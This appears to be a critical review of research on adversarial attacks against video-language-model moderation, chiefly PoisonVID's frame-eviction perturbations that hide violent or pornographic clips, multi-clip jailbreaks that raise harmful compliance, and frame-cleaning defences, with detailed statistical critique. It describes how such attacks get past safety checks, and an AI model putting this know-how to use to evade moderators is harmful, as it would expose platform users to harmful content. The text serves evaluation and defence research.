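Zhu and colleagues count a reply such as "I can't assist with that" as a detection because they assume that the harmful content triggered the model's safety training. This is reasonable if a platform sends refusals to a human reviewer, but the reply is a miss if the platform ignores them. The wording of the question might also trigger a refusal, whatever the video shows. The PoisonVID paper doesn't state how it counted refusals.

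A "yes" answer can also count as a failure to detect harmful content. Zhu and colleagues reject a "yes" if the model points to something other than the harmful content, so that lucky guesses don't count as detections. Cao and colleagues also count an attack as successful if the model misdescribes the event, and give the example of a model that labels a video harmful but calls a shooting a theft. That reply would be good enough for a platform that only needs an alert.

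When a language model does the labelling, the choice of judge affects the measured ASR. Wang and colleagues first used LLaMA-Guard-3-8B, a model trained to classify unsafe text, then repeated the evaluation with GPT-4o-mini. ASR was 5 to 13 points higher with the second judge, and on Qwen2.5-VL their attack's lead over the nearest alternative fell from 7.7 points to 1.9. The attacks ranked in the same order under both judges, but the claim of a substantial improvement depends on which one is used.

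### Two hundred videos from ten clips

Each success rate in the main PoisonVID results comes from 200 attacked videos, and Cao and colleagues give a standard error of about 2 percentage points for rates near 90%. This figure follows from the usual formula, $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/200} = 2.1\%$, which treats the 200 outcomes as independent.

They probably aren't. Each category has only ten harmful clips, so on average each clip appears in 20 videos, with the same perturbation every time. If the perturbation works badly on one clip, it may fail in most of those 20 videos. With $m$ videos per clip and a correlation $\rho$ between outcomes for the same clip, the standard error becomes

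$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big]}.$$

The paper doesn't report results for individual clips, so the correlation is unknown. If it were 0.2, for illustration, the standard error would rise to about 4.6 points, and the 200 videos would provide as much information as 42 independent ones. A 95% interval around a rate of 90% would run from roughly 81% to 99%.

| Videos | Clips | Standard error if independent | Standard error with correlation 0.2 |
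|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 2.1 points | 4.6 points |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.9 points | 4.3 points |
| 200 | 40 | 2.1 points | 2.8 points |

Cao and colleagues mention an early trial with 1,000 carriers that agreed with the results from 200, and they take this as evidence that the number of carriers makes little difference. They are probably right, but the trial can't show whether another ten clips would give the same rates. The paper acknowledges that clips are the scarcer resource.

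Averages over all six categories are more precise because they draw on 60 clips. With the same correlation, their standard error would be about 1.9 points. The large gap between PoisonVID and plain frame replacement is therefore reliable, but differences of a few points between categories or models may be noise.

Some of the supporting tests are much smaller. Cao and colleagues compared several kinds of perturbation by the VideoLLM's final answers, but with only 24 pairs of videos for each kind, any difference had a standard error of about 12 points. They sensibly based the comparison on the sampler's selections instead.

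### What SSIM and LPIPS measure

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images one small window at a time. For matching windows $x$ and $y$,

$$\text{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is a window's average brightness, $\sigma^2$ is its variance, $\sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance of the two windows, and the constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by numbers close to zero. The final score is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

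LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes two images through a trained neural network and measures the distance between the resulting internal features, which is 0 for identical images. Its designers fitted the weights to people's judgments of which of two distorted patches looked more like an original.

Cao and colleagues report both scores for several kinds of perturbation, each limited to 8/255. FGSM is an older attack that takes a single gradient step, and feature collapse is the text-free attack on frame embeddings.

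| Change to the clip | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| Feature collapse | 0.86 | 0.30 |
| PoisonVID | 0.84 | 0.31 |
| FGSM | 0.79 | 0.37 |

Random noise produces more than half as much distortion as PoisonVID on both measures, so much of PoisonVID's distortion comes from the size of the pixel changes rather than their pattern. The paper's breakdown by category is inconsistent with this table, because its SSIM values lie between 0.78 and 0.82 and no weighting of them can average 0.84. Cao and colleagues don't explain the difference.

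Neither score shows that viewers won't notice the perturbation, because an average can hide visible changes in part of the frame. PoisonVID's typical pixel change is about 6 levels out of 255, judging by another distortion measure in the paper. With SSIM's standard constants, random changes of that size would score about 0.62 on a blank wall and 0.99 on a richly textured surface. A clip could therefore have a high average even if a faint pattern is plainly visible in the sky. Scoring frames one at a time also misses effects that appear only in motion, such as a texture that stays still while the scene moves behind it.

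The PoisonVID threat model requires the event to stay recognisable, but neither metric measures this. Brightening a whole clip can lower its SSIM without making an assault harder to recognise. Blurring one small object could hide a weapon while barely changing the average score.

In a direct test, people who hadn't seen the original clips would describe the perturbed ones and separately say whether they noticed anything odd. Cao and colleagues did not run such a test.

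### Measuring compliance with MCV SafetyBench

Kang and colleagues built MCV SafetyBench to test whether varied video makes a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. It has 1,460 requests in 13 categories, with two videos per request (2,920 in total). Each video joins four generated two-second clips that relate to the request. The request comes as text in one version and appears inside the video in the other.

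The 13 categories come from OpenAI's usage policies and vary widely in severity. They include malware and physical harm, but also tailored legal, financial and health advice. The three advice categories make up 23% of the requests. A single success rate therefore combines help with serious crimes and unqualified financial advice.

GPT-4o-mini scored each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5, meaning full compliance, counted as a success. A reply that included prohibited content without fulfilling the request scored 4 and counted as a failure. Ten people scored a sample of 200 replies on the same scale. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.77 with one another and 0.62 with GPT-4o-mini's. GPT-4o-mini's scores are clearly informative, but the correlation doesn't show how often it agrees with people on whether a reply deserves a 4 or a 5, which determines the attack success rate (ASR).

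All eight models in the main tests had their highest attack success rate (ASR) with four clips. When the request came as text, going from one clip to four raised the ASR by 7.9 points on average, with gains ranging from 0.3 points for LLaVA-Video-7B to 18 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When the request appeared in the video, the average gain was 3.1 points. In tests of two commercial models with up to five clips and the request in the video, adding clips raised the ASR from 34% to 41% on Gemini-2.5-Flash but lowered it from 26% to 23% on GPT-5-mini.

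To separate variety from length, Kang and colleagues repeated one clip four times. These are the rates with the request inside the video:

| Model | One clip | Same clip four times | Four different clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69% | 64% | 80% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 72% | 55% | 73% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 64% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 50% | 28% | 51% |

Kang and colleagues conclude that diverse content, not length, makes the models vulnerable. The table supports the claim about length. But repetition lowered the ASR on every model, so comparing four different clips with four identical ones exaggerates the benefit of variety. Four different clips made a clear difference over a single clip only on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

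Kang and colleagues propose a defence that takes one random frame from the video and prompts the same model to judge whether that image is safe. If the model judges the image unsafe, the filter blocks the video. This cut the average ASR on the four models in the table from 67.3% to 17.4%, compared with 29.5% for the better of two defensive prompts. With the filter, ASR ranged from 0.6% on Qwen3-VL-8B to 33.6% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They report no false-alarm rate on harmless videos, so a model that judged almost every image unsafe would also score very well on this test.

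A single frame is enough here because the harmful material runs through the whole video. In a two-minute upload with a 4-second harmful clip, a random frame would come from the clip only about 3% of the time. The filter's success against forced compliance is therefore no evidence that it would work against PoisonVID.

### A defensive system prompt

Wang and colleagues also argue that models are less safe with video than with still images. They turned six kinds of still-image input into videos and tested both forms on five models. The average ASR was higher with video for three of the six and lower for the other three, which only weakly supports the general claim. Their own video attack had the highest average ASR, at 36.4%.

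The researchers then wrote a system prompt (a standing instruction from the developer) telling the model to examine video with particular care. It reduced the attack success rate of an older image attack from 24.3% to 0.6%, and that of the same attack in video form from 25.0% to zero. Against their new attack, the prompt reduced the rate only from 38.8% to 26.3%. An earlier defensive prompt designed for images reduced it only to 35.6%.

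Wang and colleagues don't name the model in this test or report how often the prompt makes it refuse harmless requests. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 160 requests. With that sample size, the 12.5-point improvement would have a standard error of about 5 points if the two runs were independent.

### Harmful footage and the limits on replication

The 60 harmful clips in the PoisonVID experiments came from two research datasets, RLVS and XD-Violence, and from public video platforms. Cao and colleagues had no licence to redistribute the platform footage and no consent from the people in it. They kept the clips on restricted storage and did all the viewing themselves, so they ran no perceptual study.

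Kang and colleagues used generated videos, which avoids filming real victims, and published their code and data. Their ten human raters did watch the videos, under a protocol that an ethics board had approved. The two projects made different trade-offs between protecting people and letting others check the work.

Cao and colleagues plan to release their evaluation protocol, the identifiers of the harmless carriers, the prompt templates and the analysis scripts. They plan to share the optimisation code 90 days after they notify the developers of the samplers and models, and only with researchers who identify themselves and state a research purpose. They had not notified anyone when they submitted the paper, because doing so would have broken the anonymity of peer review. They will never release the clips, the perturbations, the depiction sets or the record of which clips succeeded.

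According to the paper, the openly released material is enough to check every reported number, but nobody can rebuild the exact set of clips. Other researchers could repeat the procedure on their own footage, but if they got a lower success rate, they couldn't tell whether the clips, the captions or a difference in the code caused it.

Withholding the footage and the perturbations is easy to justify, since together they would let someone evade a moderator. The case for withholding the success records is weaker. Ten anonymous success rates for each category would not help anyone evade a moderator, and readers could use them to calculate the within-clip correlation that the standard errors depend on.

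Zhu and colleagues used PoisonVID in a separate study that extends the original work. It is not an independent replication, because three of the four PoisonVID authors also worked on it.

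## Transfer to unseen models, and the stage at which detection fails

PoisonVID hid harmful clips from six open VideoLLMs about 90% of the time on average. Cao and colleagues attribute this to frame selection. They argue that the perturbation lowers the harmful frames' relevance scores, so the sampler drops them and the VideoLLM has too little evidence left to report the harmful content. Their measurements support this explanation for AKS. The attack succeeds just as often with DKS, but in their selection tests the same kind of perturbation removed no harmful frames under DKS.

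### The main experiment

The revised study used 200 carriers and 60 harmful clips, ten each for violence, crime, pornography, terrorism, scams and suicide. Each 4-second clip replaced a random part of a carrier, and the sampler passed 32 frames to the VideoLLM. Cao and colleagues prepared the perturbations on BLIP and combined the three prompt-guided samplers with the six VideoLLMs to make 18 pairs.

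The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for a yes-or-no question, averaged over the six categories. The last row gives the average for frame replacement, which inserts the same clips without a perturbation.

| VideoLLM | DKS | AKS | FRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B-Qwen2 | 93% | 92% | 91% |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 84% | 87% | 85% |
| ShareGPT4Video | 97% | 93% | 97% |
| Qwen3-VL | 96% | 91% | 92% |
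| InternVL3.5-8B | 87% | 84% | 90% |
| Molmo2 | 86% | 86% | 88% |
| PoisonVID, average | 90% | 89% | 91% |
| Frame replacement, average | 42% | 30% | 17% |

The perturbation gave the largest gains where frame replacement did worst, about 74 points on FRAG and 48 on DKS. The newer models that the revised paper added, Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5-8B and Molmo2, missed 89% of the clips on average, compared with 91% for the three older models.

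Random noise within the same pixel limit and FGSM, the single-step gradient attack, both left the success rate at about the level of frame replacement, although FGSM distorts the clip more than PoisonVID does. The results therefore depend on the pattern of the pixel changes and can't be explained by visible damage to the footage. One gradient step wasn't enough to find an effective pattern.

The smaller 2025 version of the study used 100 carriers, 15 clips in three categories and three VideoLLMs. Its average success rates ranged from 82% to 99%. For the nine sampler-model pairs in both versions, the averages differ by at most 3 points. The frame replacement baseline varied more, falling from 66% to 55% in the revised study for LLaVA-Video with DKS. The choice of clips can therefore affect the perturbation's measured contribution even when it doesn't affect PoisonVID's own success rate.

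### What has to transfer

The attacker used no gradients from any of the six VideoLLMs, but in the 2025 version one of them, LLaVA-Video-7B-Qwen2, was also the shadow VideoLLM that described the harmful clips during preparation. That role can't explain the high rates on the other models, and ShareGPT4Video did no worse than LLaVA-Video with any of the samplers. However, the table doesn't contain six independent tests of transfer, because Cao and colleagues fitted the same three samplers to every model. If a sampler drops the whole harmful clip, no VideoLLM behind it can report the clip, whatever encoder or language model it uses. If the failure occurs at selection, one would expect similar success rates across very different models.

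If this explanation is right, the perturbation only has to transfer from the surrogate to the model that scores the frames. Tang and colleagues' default version of AKS scores frames with BLIP, which is also the attacker's surrogate, so no transfer is needed. Against DKS, the perturbation has to transfer to CLIP, and against FRAG, to a full multimodal model, which is even less similar to BLIP.

PoisonVID's averages against AKS and the other two are within 2 points of one another. If eviction caused most of the misses, PoisonVID should do clearly better against AKS. Either the perturbation transfers unusually well between scorers, or something other than eviction also causes misses.

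### Question type

PoisonVID's success rate, averaged over all 18 pairs and six categories, was 90% for yes-or-no questions and 94% for requests to describe or summarise the video. Much of the difference came from the violence and crime categories. For scams, the rate was 92% for yes-or-no questions, 94% for descriptions and 93% for summaries.

Cao and colleagues don't give the corresponding rates for frame replacement, so it isn't clear how much of the increase comes from the perturbation. If the sampler scored frames against the same clip caption for every question, the VideoLLM received the same frames each time, and the increase came entirely from how the model answered.

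### Clip length

Longer clips are harder to hide. In the 2025 version, Cao and colleagues tested clips of different lengths on LLaVA-Video. With 10-second clips, the attack still succeeded more than 60% of the time on average. With 36-second clips, which would fill 30% of a two-minute video, it succeeded 68% of the time against DKS but much less often against AKS and FRAG. The researchers attribute the difference to DKS's rule against near-copies.

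FRAG's results show that the perturbation doesn't keep every harmful frame from being selected. When the harmful clip lasted 24 seconds, the attack's success rate for pornography fell below 10%, meaning the model found the pornography in over 90% of the videos. In a two-minute video, a clip of that length supplies about 51 of FRAG's 256 candidate frames. The other 205 or so are harmless and could fill all 32 places, so complete suppression would have kept the whole clip out. Some perturbed frames must therefore have ranked high enough for FRAG to select them.

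This result also limits how much the perturbation can be interfering with the VideoLLM itself. Every frame of the clip was perturbed, yet LLaVA-Video recognised the pornography when it received enough of it. However, a single perturbation had to cover six times as many frames as in the main experiment, so it may have been weaker on each frame.

### The evidence for failure at selection

Cao and colleagues tested frame selection directly with pairs of videos that had the same carrier and insertion point and differed only in the perturbation. AKS kept an average of 1.69 of the inserted clip's four candidate frames without the perturbation and 0.71 with it, so the perturbation must have caused the drop.

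The result also held on other subsets of carriers. Across the tests in which AKS scored frames against a caption, the perturbation made AKS drop between 54% and 66% of the harmful frames it would otherwise have kept.

The number of harmful frames barely changed under uniform or similarity-based sampling. This is expected for uniform sampling, which selects frames without regard to their content. Similarity-based sampling compares frames with one another rather than with a description, and the cut from the carrier to the clip remains a large visual change after the perturbation. The contrast with AKS fits the claim that the perturbation works by changing relevance scores.

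A separate comparison of four perturbations with the same pixel limit shows how the score relates to eviction. Feature collapse is the attack that uses no text.

| Perturbation | Mean relevance of harmful frames | Harmful frames removed from the selection |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.99 | None |
| FGSM | 0.93 | None |
| Feature collapse | 0.003 | A third |
| PoisonVID | 0.0003 | Over half |

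About two-thirds of the harmful frames stayed in the selection, even with a score of 0.003 rather than 0.99. Many harmless frames also score close to zero, so a harmful frame can lose almost its entire score and still outrank them. The 2025 version cited a score drop of several orders of magnitude as the reason the attack works. That drop shows that the optimisation succeeded on the scorer, but we need to count the harmful frames in the selection to know whether the sampler excluded them.

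The paired tests establish that the perturbation removes harmful frames from AKS's selection. This removal plausibly causes the missed detections, but the tests do not establish that. According to the 2025 version, the samplers usually kept one or two harmful frames with the perturbation and three or four without it. One or two is close to the single harmful frame that uniform sampling selects, which VideoLLMs usually fail to report. The perturbation may therefore cancel the advantage of prompt guidance without removing every harmful frame.

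### Where eviction and success come apart

If eviction explains PoisonVID's success, a perturbation that evicts nothing should do no better than frame replacement. Cao and colleagues' results allow a rough check of this prediction. The researchers prepared perturbations on BLIP and on CLIP, then tested each against AKS and DKS. The table combines the eviction rates from the selection tests with the success rates from separate experiments on LLaVA-Video.

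| Sampler and its scorer | Surrogate | Harmful frames evicted | ASR on LLaVA-Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| AKS (BLIP) | BLIP | 64% | 92% |
| AKS (BLIP) | CLIP | 0% | 73% |
| DKS (CLIP) | CLIP | 13% | 92% |
| DKS (CLIP) | BLIP | 0% | 93% |

Whether the attacker's surrogate matches the sampler's scorer strongly affects eviction but has much less effect on the success rate. With DKS, a BLIP-based perturbation evicted nothing and still succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 55% for frame replacement. With AKS, a CLIP-based perturbation also evicted nothing and succeeded 73% of the time. In the 2025 version, which gives a baseline for AKS, the CLIP-based perturbation succeeded 71% of the time and frame replacement 44%. Measured eviction can't explain these gains of 38 and 27 points over frame replacement.

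Eviction probably still matters under AKS, where switching the surrogate from CLIP to BLIP raised the success rate from 73% to 92%. The 19-point increase is a reasonable first estimate of eviction's contribution, but perturbations made on different surrogates may also affect the VideoLLM differently.

The DKS results also undermine Cao and colleagues' earlier interpretation that BLIP is the more transferable surrogate. In the 2025 version, they cited as evidence that BLIP-based perturbations did almost as well against DKS as CLIP-based ones. But in the later selection tests, BLIP-based perturbations didn't displace any frames under DKS, so their success there can't come from transfer to DKS's scorer, at least in the version of DKS that those tests used.

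A perturbation optimised against the average of the BLIP and CLIP scores reached 94% with DKS but only 71% with AKS, slightly below CLIP alone. The researchers attribute the AKS result to CLIP's weaker transfer. No eviction rate is available for the combined version, so it isn't clear whether the perturbation failed to lower the BLIP score enough or lowered it without changing the selection.

### Why DKS may keep low-scoring frames

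DKS's rule against near-copies probably explains its low eviction rates. Suppose a carrier has 130 candidate frames but only 25 that differ enough from one another. DKS selects those 25, skips the rest as near-copies, and still has seven places to fill when it reaches the harmful frames at the bottom. Those frames look nothing like the carrier, so DKS selects at least one.

Cao and colleagues' description of DKS includes picks spread over the timeline, which would have a similar effect. Under either rule, lowering the relevance score may do little even when the attacker has the right scorer, which would explain why CLIP-based perturbations evicted only 13%.

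### The problem with the selection tests

The samplers used to measure eviction rates may behave differently from those used to measure success rates. Cao and colleagues measured eviction at a reduced scale with their own reimplementation of the samplers, and they warn that their scorer for FRAG may not match the one in the main experiments. They conclude that they can't determine from these measurements how much of the success against FRAG comes from eviction.

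The same caution applies to DKS. If the 2025 version's count of one or two remaining harmful frames held for DKS in the main experiments, the perturbation did remove harmful frames there, and there would be no conflict with the success rate. Only the reimplementation's result would then differ from the others.

The difference in scale probably isn't the reason, however. The selection tests drew 32 frames from about 136 candidates, while the main experiments drew them from 60 to 130. The budget test on AKS showed that a sampler is harder to attack when it keeps a larger share of its candidates, with eviction falling from 66% at 32 frames to 54% at 64. The smaller pools in the main experiments should therefore have made eviction harder. If the discrepancy is real, it would have to come from the code, for example from a different similarity threshold in DKS.

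### What could go wrong after selection

If the reimplementation is accurate, perturbed frames reach the VideoLLM under DKS but it fails to report them, which would mean that the perturbation causes the signal loss. LLaVA-Video encodes images with SigLIP, which is trained like CLIP to match images with text, so pixel changes that lower BLIP's image-text match score could plausibly disrupt SigLIP as well.

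The effect would have to hide the event in about 84% of the videos that LLaVA-Video otherwise gets right, which would be surprisingly large. At the same pixel limit, I2V-MLLM changed only 25% to 32% of correct answers on LLaVA-NeXT-Video and Chat-UniVi.

Two differences weaken this comparison as evidence against the signal-loss explanation. PoisonVID pushes the frames away from a description of the event the moderator asks about, so it may hide that event more efficiently than a general attack would. Under DKS, LLaVA-Video also already misses more than half of the unperturbed clips, so a small loss of evidence could change many of its remaining correct answers.

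Zhu and colleagues provide more direct evidence that a VideoLLM can fail to report harmful content in the selected frames. They took PoisonVID videos that had already fooled each model and edited only the frames the sampler had selected. Such an edit can't bring back an evicted frame, so if it genuinely restores detection, the VideoLLM had received harmful footage and overlooked it. Most recovery rates were in single digits, but one edit recovered 41% of the pornographic videos for a 32B LLaVA model with FRAG, so eviction was evidently incomplete in a large share of the successful attacks on that combination. The study covered AKS and FRAG but not DKS, the sampler for which the question is most open.

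Their test suggests that such footage might be lost during token compression, though they ran it on corner-window and overlay videos, not on PoisonVID. The table shows how many percentage points the harmful detection rate rose when they removed the compression step.

| Model | Crime | Pornography | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B-Qwen2 | 0.0 | +4.0 | +2.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B-DPO | +6.5 | +6.8 | +0.2 |
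| The 32B LLaVA model | +17.0 | +14.8 | +6.2 |
| ShareGPT4Video-8B | +0.2 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| VideoLLaMA3 | +4.8 | +28.0 | −4.0 |

Compression clearly removes evidence that some models could have used, but it made little difference to LLaVA-Video-7B-Qwen2, the model with the unexplained DKS result. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this model's visual representation holds no usable sign of the harmful content in the first place. In the frame replacement paper, however, Cao and colleagues used a probe and found usable evidence in the output of the same model's encoder. If both measurements are right, the evidence survives encoding and is lost when the language model combines it with the question. The two findings may also be compatible because a trained probe can detect traces too faint for a language model to use.

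### Why uniform sampling is a weak control

Uniform sampling seems to isolate the later stages, because the perturbation can't change which frames the sampler selects. Any rise in the success rate must then come from the VideoLLM. Cao and colleagues tested uniform sampling on Qwen3-VL and got the same success rate, 87.5%, for every perturbation they tried. They describe this as the only possible outcome for a sampler that doesn't score frames.

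The rates could have differed, because the selected frames contain different pixels, which could have changed the model's answers. The identical rates are therefore some evidence against signal loss, but the test had limited ability to detect it. If it used 24 videos per perturbation, as the neighbouring tests did, the model missed 21 clips and caught three. Even if the perturbation hid the event in half of the videos that the model would otherwise catch, there would be a one-in-eight chance that all three detections survived and the rate stayed the same.

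The 2025 version has the same ceiling under uniform sampling. PoisonVID reached 96% on LLaVA-Video, 96% on VideoLLaMA2 and 99% on ShareGPT4Video, but plain frame replacement had already reached 95%, 97% and 98% on those models in the earlier paper by Cao and colleagues. The revised paper says that the perturbation adds little there, which is more accurate than the 2025 version's claim that these rates prove PoisonVID generalises to older samplers.

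Uniform sampling also passes only about one harmful frame to the model, while prompt-guided samplers can pass three or four. A model that ignores a single harmful frame, perturbed or not, may still respond to four unperturbed harmful frames but miss four perturbed ones.

### A test that would separate the two explanations

A test that bypasses the sampler would settle the dispute. It would give the VideoLLM the same harmful frames with and without the perturbation, while keeping the number of frames, their order, the harmless frames and the question the same. Cao and colleagues don't report such a test.

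Let $A(s,p)$ be the attack success rate when the model receives selection $s$ with pixels $p$. The selection is either the one the sampler makes from the unperturbed video ($s_0$) or the one it makes from the perturbed video ($s_1$), and the harmful frames are either clean ($p_0$) or perturbed ($p_1$). The total effect of the perturbation then splits into two parts:

$$A(s_1,p_1)-A(s_0,p_0)=\underbrace{\big[A(s_0,p_1)-A(s_0,p_0)\big]}_{\text{signal loss}}+\underbrace{\big[A(s_1,p_1)-A(s_0,p_1)\big]}_{\text{eviction}}.$$

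Existing experiments measure the two rates on the left. For LLaVA-Video with DKS, they are 93% and 55%, a total effect of 38 points. The experiments don't measure $A(s_0,p_1)$, the success rate when the model receives the original selection with perturbed pixels. If this rate stays near 55%, eviction is responsible and the reimplementation of DKS was misleading. If it rises to around 93%, the VideoLLM is failing to report frames it has received.

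The remaining combination, $A(s_1,p_0)$, uses the reduced frame selection with clean pixels, so it would show whether losing frames is enough on its own. The two causes may also reinforce each other, since a weakened signal could matter more when only one harmful frame remains. In that case, the share assigned to each cause would depend on the order of the calculation, and detecting the interaction would require all four rates.

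The test should use the samplers from the main experiments and include a random-noise version of the clip, to measure how often answers change for no systematic reason. It would also need more than 24 pairs. A 38-point effect would probably be detectable with 24, but if two causes contributed equally, each would account for only 19 points, with a standard error of about 12.

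## Defences that clean the frames

When harmful frames still reach the VideoLLM after an attack, a platform could try to clean them before the model processes them. Many tools remove adversarial perturbations from images, and a platform can often add one without retraining its model. In DEFTEVAL, a study by Zhu and colleagues, such tools recovered only about 4% of the harmful videos that the models had missed.

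### What each tool assumes about the attack

DEFTEVAL covers ten image defences and one video defence, each aimed at a particular kind of pixel change. The last column of the table shows the average of the harmful detection rates (HDR) printed in the study.

| Approach | Defences | Assumption about the attack | Mean HDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purification | ComDefend, DiffPure, Quilting, SuperRes | A small perturbation makes the frame unlike a natural image, and rebuilding the frame removes it | 4% |
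| Denoising | ICC, PIXD, TVM | The perturbation is faint, fine-grained and mostly outside the important parts of the picture | 4% |
| Randomisation | RAND | The perturbation works only at the size and position for which the attacker optimised it | 3% |
| Patch removal | LGS, PAD | The attack occupies one small region that differs from its surroundings | 5% |
| Video purification | VideoPure | The perturbation runs through the whole clip, and cleaning the frames together removes it | 3% |

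DiffPure illustrates the main trade-off in purification. It mixes the frame $x$ with random noise $\epsilon$,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

and then uses a diffusion model, an image generator that learned to remove noise, to produce a clean picture. The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from about 1 towards 0 as the step $t$ increases, so later steps contain more noise. More noise covers more of the perturbation, but Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *VideoPure*, point out that it also destroys more of the original structure. The generator fills the gaps with what natural pictures usually contain, which is risky if the evidence is a small detail.

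Purification and denoising assume that an attack makes small changes to frames that remain recognisable, which describes PoisonVID fairly well. Patch removal assumes that the perturbation is confined to part of the frame, but PoisonVID's covers the whole frame.

Frame replacement, the corner window and the transparent overlay, the three older attacks in the study, add harmful footage but no adversarial perturbation, so a cleaning tool has nothing useful to remove and may damage the evidence.

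### Cleaning before or after selection

A defence $d$ can clean the frames at two points. In DEFTEVAL, it cleans only the frames that the sampler has already selected:

$$S = \pi(V,q), \qquad y = h\big(g(d(V_S)),\,q\big).$$

The alternative is to clean the video first and let the sampler choose from the result:

$$S = \pi(d(V),q), \qquad y = h\big(g(d(V)_S),\,q\big).$$

With the first method, the defence can't change the selection $S$, so it can't recover a harmful frame that the sampler has dropped. The second method could raise a harmful frame's relevance score enough for the sampler to select it again. It also takes more computation, because the defence has to clean every candidate frame (for FRAG, 256 frames instead of 32).

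DEFTEVAL therefore can't show whether cleaning would stop PoisonVID from evicting frames. Its PoisonVID results depend on harmful frames that survived selection.

### What cleaning recovered

Zhu and colleagues tested eleven defences on five VideoLLMs against five attacks (PoisonVID with AKS, PoisonVID with FRAG, and the three older attacks) across three categories of harm. Each of the 825 combinations used 100 videos that had already fooled the model.

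The average HDR was 4.9% for the omission attacks (PoisonVID and frame replacement) and 3.0% for the corner window and overlay, which rely on signal loss. Zhu and colleagues stress the 3.0% figure. Every selected frame in those videos contains harmful footage, so the sampler can't be responsible for the low recovery rate.

The paper's description of defences as least effective against PoisonVID doesn't hold for the FRAG version. The printed results average about 7.6% for PoisonVID with FRAG, 3.9% for both PoisonVID with AKS and the corner window, 3.2% for frame replacement and 2.2% for the overlay. Without the FRAG videos, the omission average would be about 3.5%, close to the 3.0% for signal loss.

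More harmful frames may have survived selection under FRAG. PoisonVID also adds a perturbation that a cleaning tool could remove, which the paper's general account overlooks. Zhu and colleagues argue that removing perturbations is the wrong response to harmful content in unperturbed frames. That argument applies to the three older attacks. For PoisonVID, the problem is that cleaning happens after the perturbation has influenced which frames are selected.

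The researchers also tested whether cleaning makes harmful content easier to recognise. They used SigLIP, the type of image encoder in LLaVA-Video, to measure how well the selected frames matched a description of the harm. For omission attacks, they recorded how much better the best frame matched than the median frame. For the other attacks, they compared the change in the match for the correct category with the change for the two incorrect ones.

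No defence improved either measure by more than 1.3%. DiffPure lowered them by 5.7% and 18.0%, and VideoPure by 21.1% and 29.3%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that these defences have no way to restore the harmful signal. However, the measures don't predict detection well. SuperRes left both almost unchanged but had the lowest average HDR, at about 2%, while VideoPure, which lowered them most, had an average HDR of 3.4%.

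This test is also relevant to whether PoisonVID's perturbation disrupts the VideoLLM's own encoder. If it does, successful cleaning should make the remaining harmful frames stand out more to SigLIP, but the results show almost no sign of that. However, the omission figures also include frame replacement videos, which have no perturbation and could hide an improvement in the PoisonVID videos.

### How much the choice of defence matters

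Zhu and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in HDR each factor explains. The model explains 25.4%, the category of harm 9.4%, the attack 7.9% and the defence 3.1%. The 32B LLaVA model and VideoLLaMA3 averaged about 8%, LLaVA-Video-7B-Qwen2 and ShareGPT4Video about 2%, and LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B-DPO 0.1%.

The researchers conclude that the choice of defence matters least, and that a platform's choice of model may matter more. This fairly summarises the averages, but a model that rarely recognises harm will have a low HDR whatever the defence, so the 25.4% partly reflects the models' own ability to recognise harmful content.

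The remaining 54.2% of the variation comes from interactions between the factors and from chance. With 100 independent videos per combination, chance would explain only about 8 of those 54 percentage points. Much of the rest is unrelated to the defence, because models also differ in which categories and attacks they handle well. But the choice of defence can still matter a lot in particular combinations.

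For pornography in a corner window, the 32B model's HDR ranged from 5% with SuperRes to 42% with PAD. The PAD result is surprising because one might expect a patch remover to erase the window. Even on average across all models, attacks and categories, ComDefend recovered about three times as many videos as SuperRes (6.3% against 1.9%). A platform that already has a model would learn more by testing several defences on it than by relying on the 3.1% figure.

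The printed results also appear to contain an error. For LLaVA-Video-7B-Qwen2, the figures for DiffPure and PAD are identical in all 15 combinations of attack and category. The two methods work so differently that this is unlikely to be a coincidence, and one set may be a copy of the other. The values are low and make up a small part of the data, so correcting them would barely change the overall average, but readers cannot use them to compare the two defences on that model.

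### Why VideoPure struggles with sparse frames

VideoPure cleans the frames of a clip together, using a text-to-video generator. It adds noise to a compressed representation of the clip and removes it again, while trying to keep the motion consistent. If $z_i$ is the cleaned representation of frame $i$, and $O_i$ is the optical flow between that frame and the next, one part of its objective is

$$L_{\text{temp}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N-1} \big\|\text{Warp}(z_{i+1}, O_i) - z_i\big\|_1.$$

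Warping moves the content of the next frame back along the estimated motion. If the two frames show the same scene a moment apart, the warped frame should match the current one, so the penalty is small. In principle, this penalty could help against PoisonVID, whose texture stays fixed while the scene moves beneath it.

Jiang and colleagues tested VideoPure on classifiers that label short action clips, using a perturbation limit of 4/255 in most experiments. Accuracy averaged over six attacks was 79% to 86% with VideoPure, depending on the classifier and dataset, and 67% to 75% with the stronger version of DiffPure.

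Those averages may overstate how robust VideoPure is. In one set of tests, the defended classifier correctly classified 96% of clean videos, 94% after a standard attack and 100% after a version of that attack adapted to the defence. An attacker who knows about the defence should do at least as well as one who doesn't, so the adapted attack probably failed to find effective perturbations.

In DEFTEVAL, VideoPure received 32 frames spread over the whole video. With uniform sampling, neighbouring frames in a two-minute video are almost four seconds apart. They may show different shots, in which case the estimated flow between them doesn't describe real movement. VideoPure's average HDR was 3.4%, slightly below the 4.2% average for the image defences.

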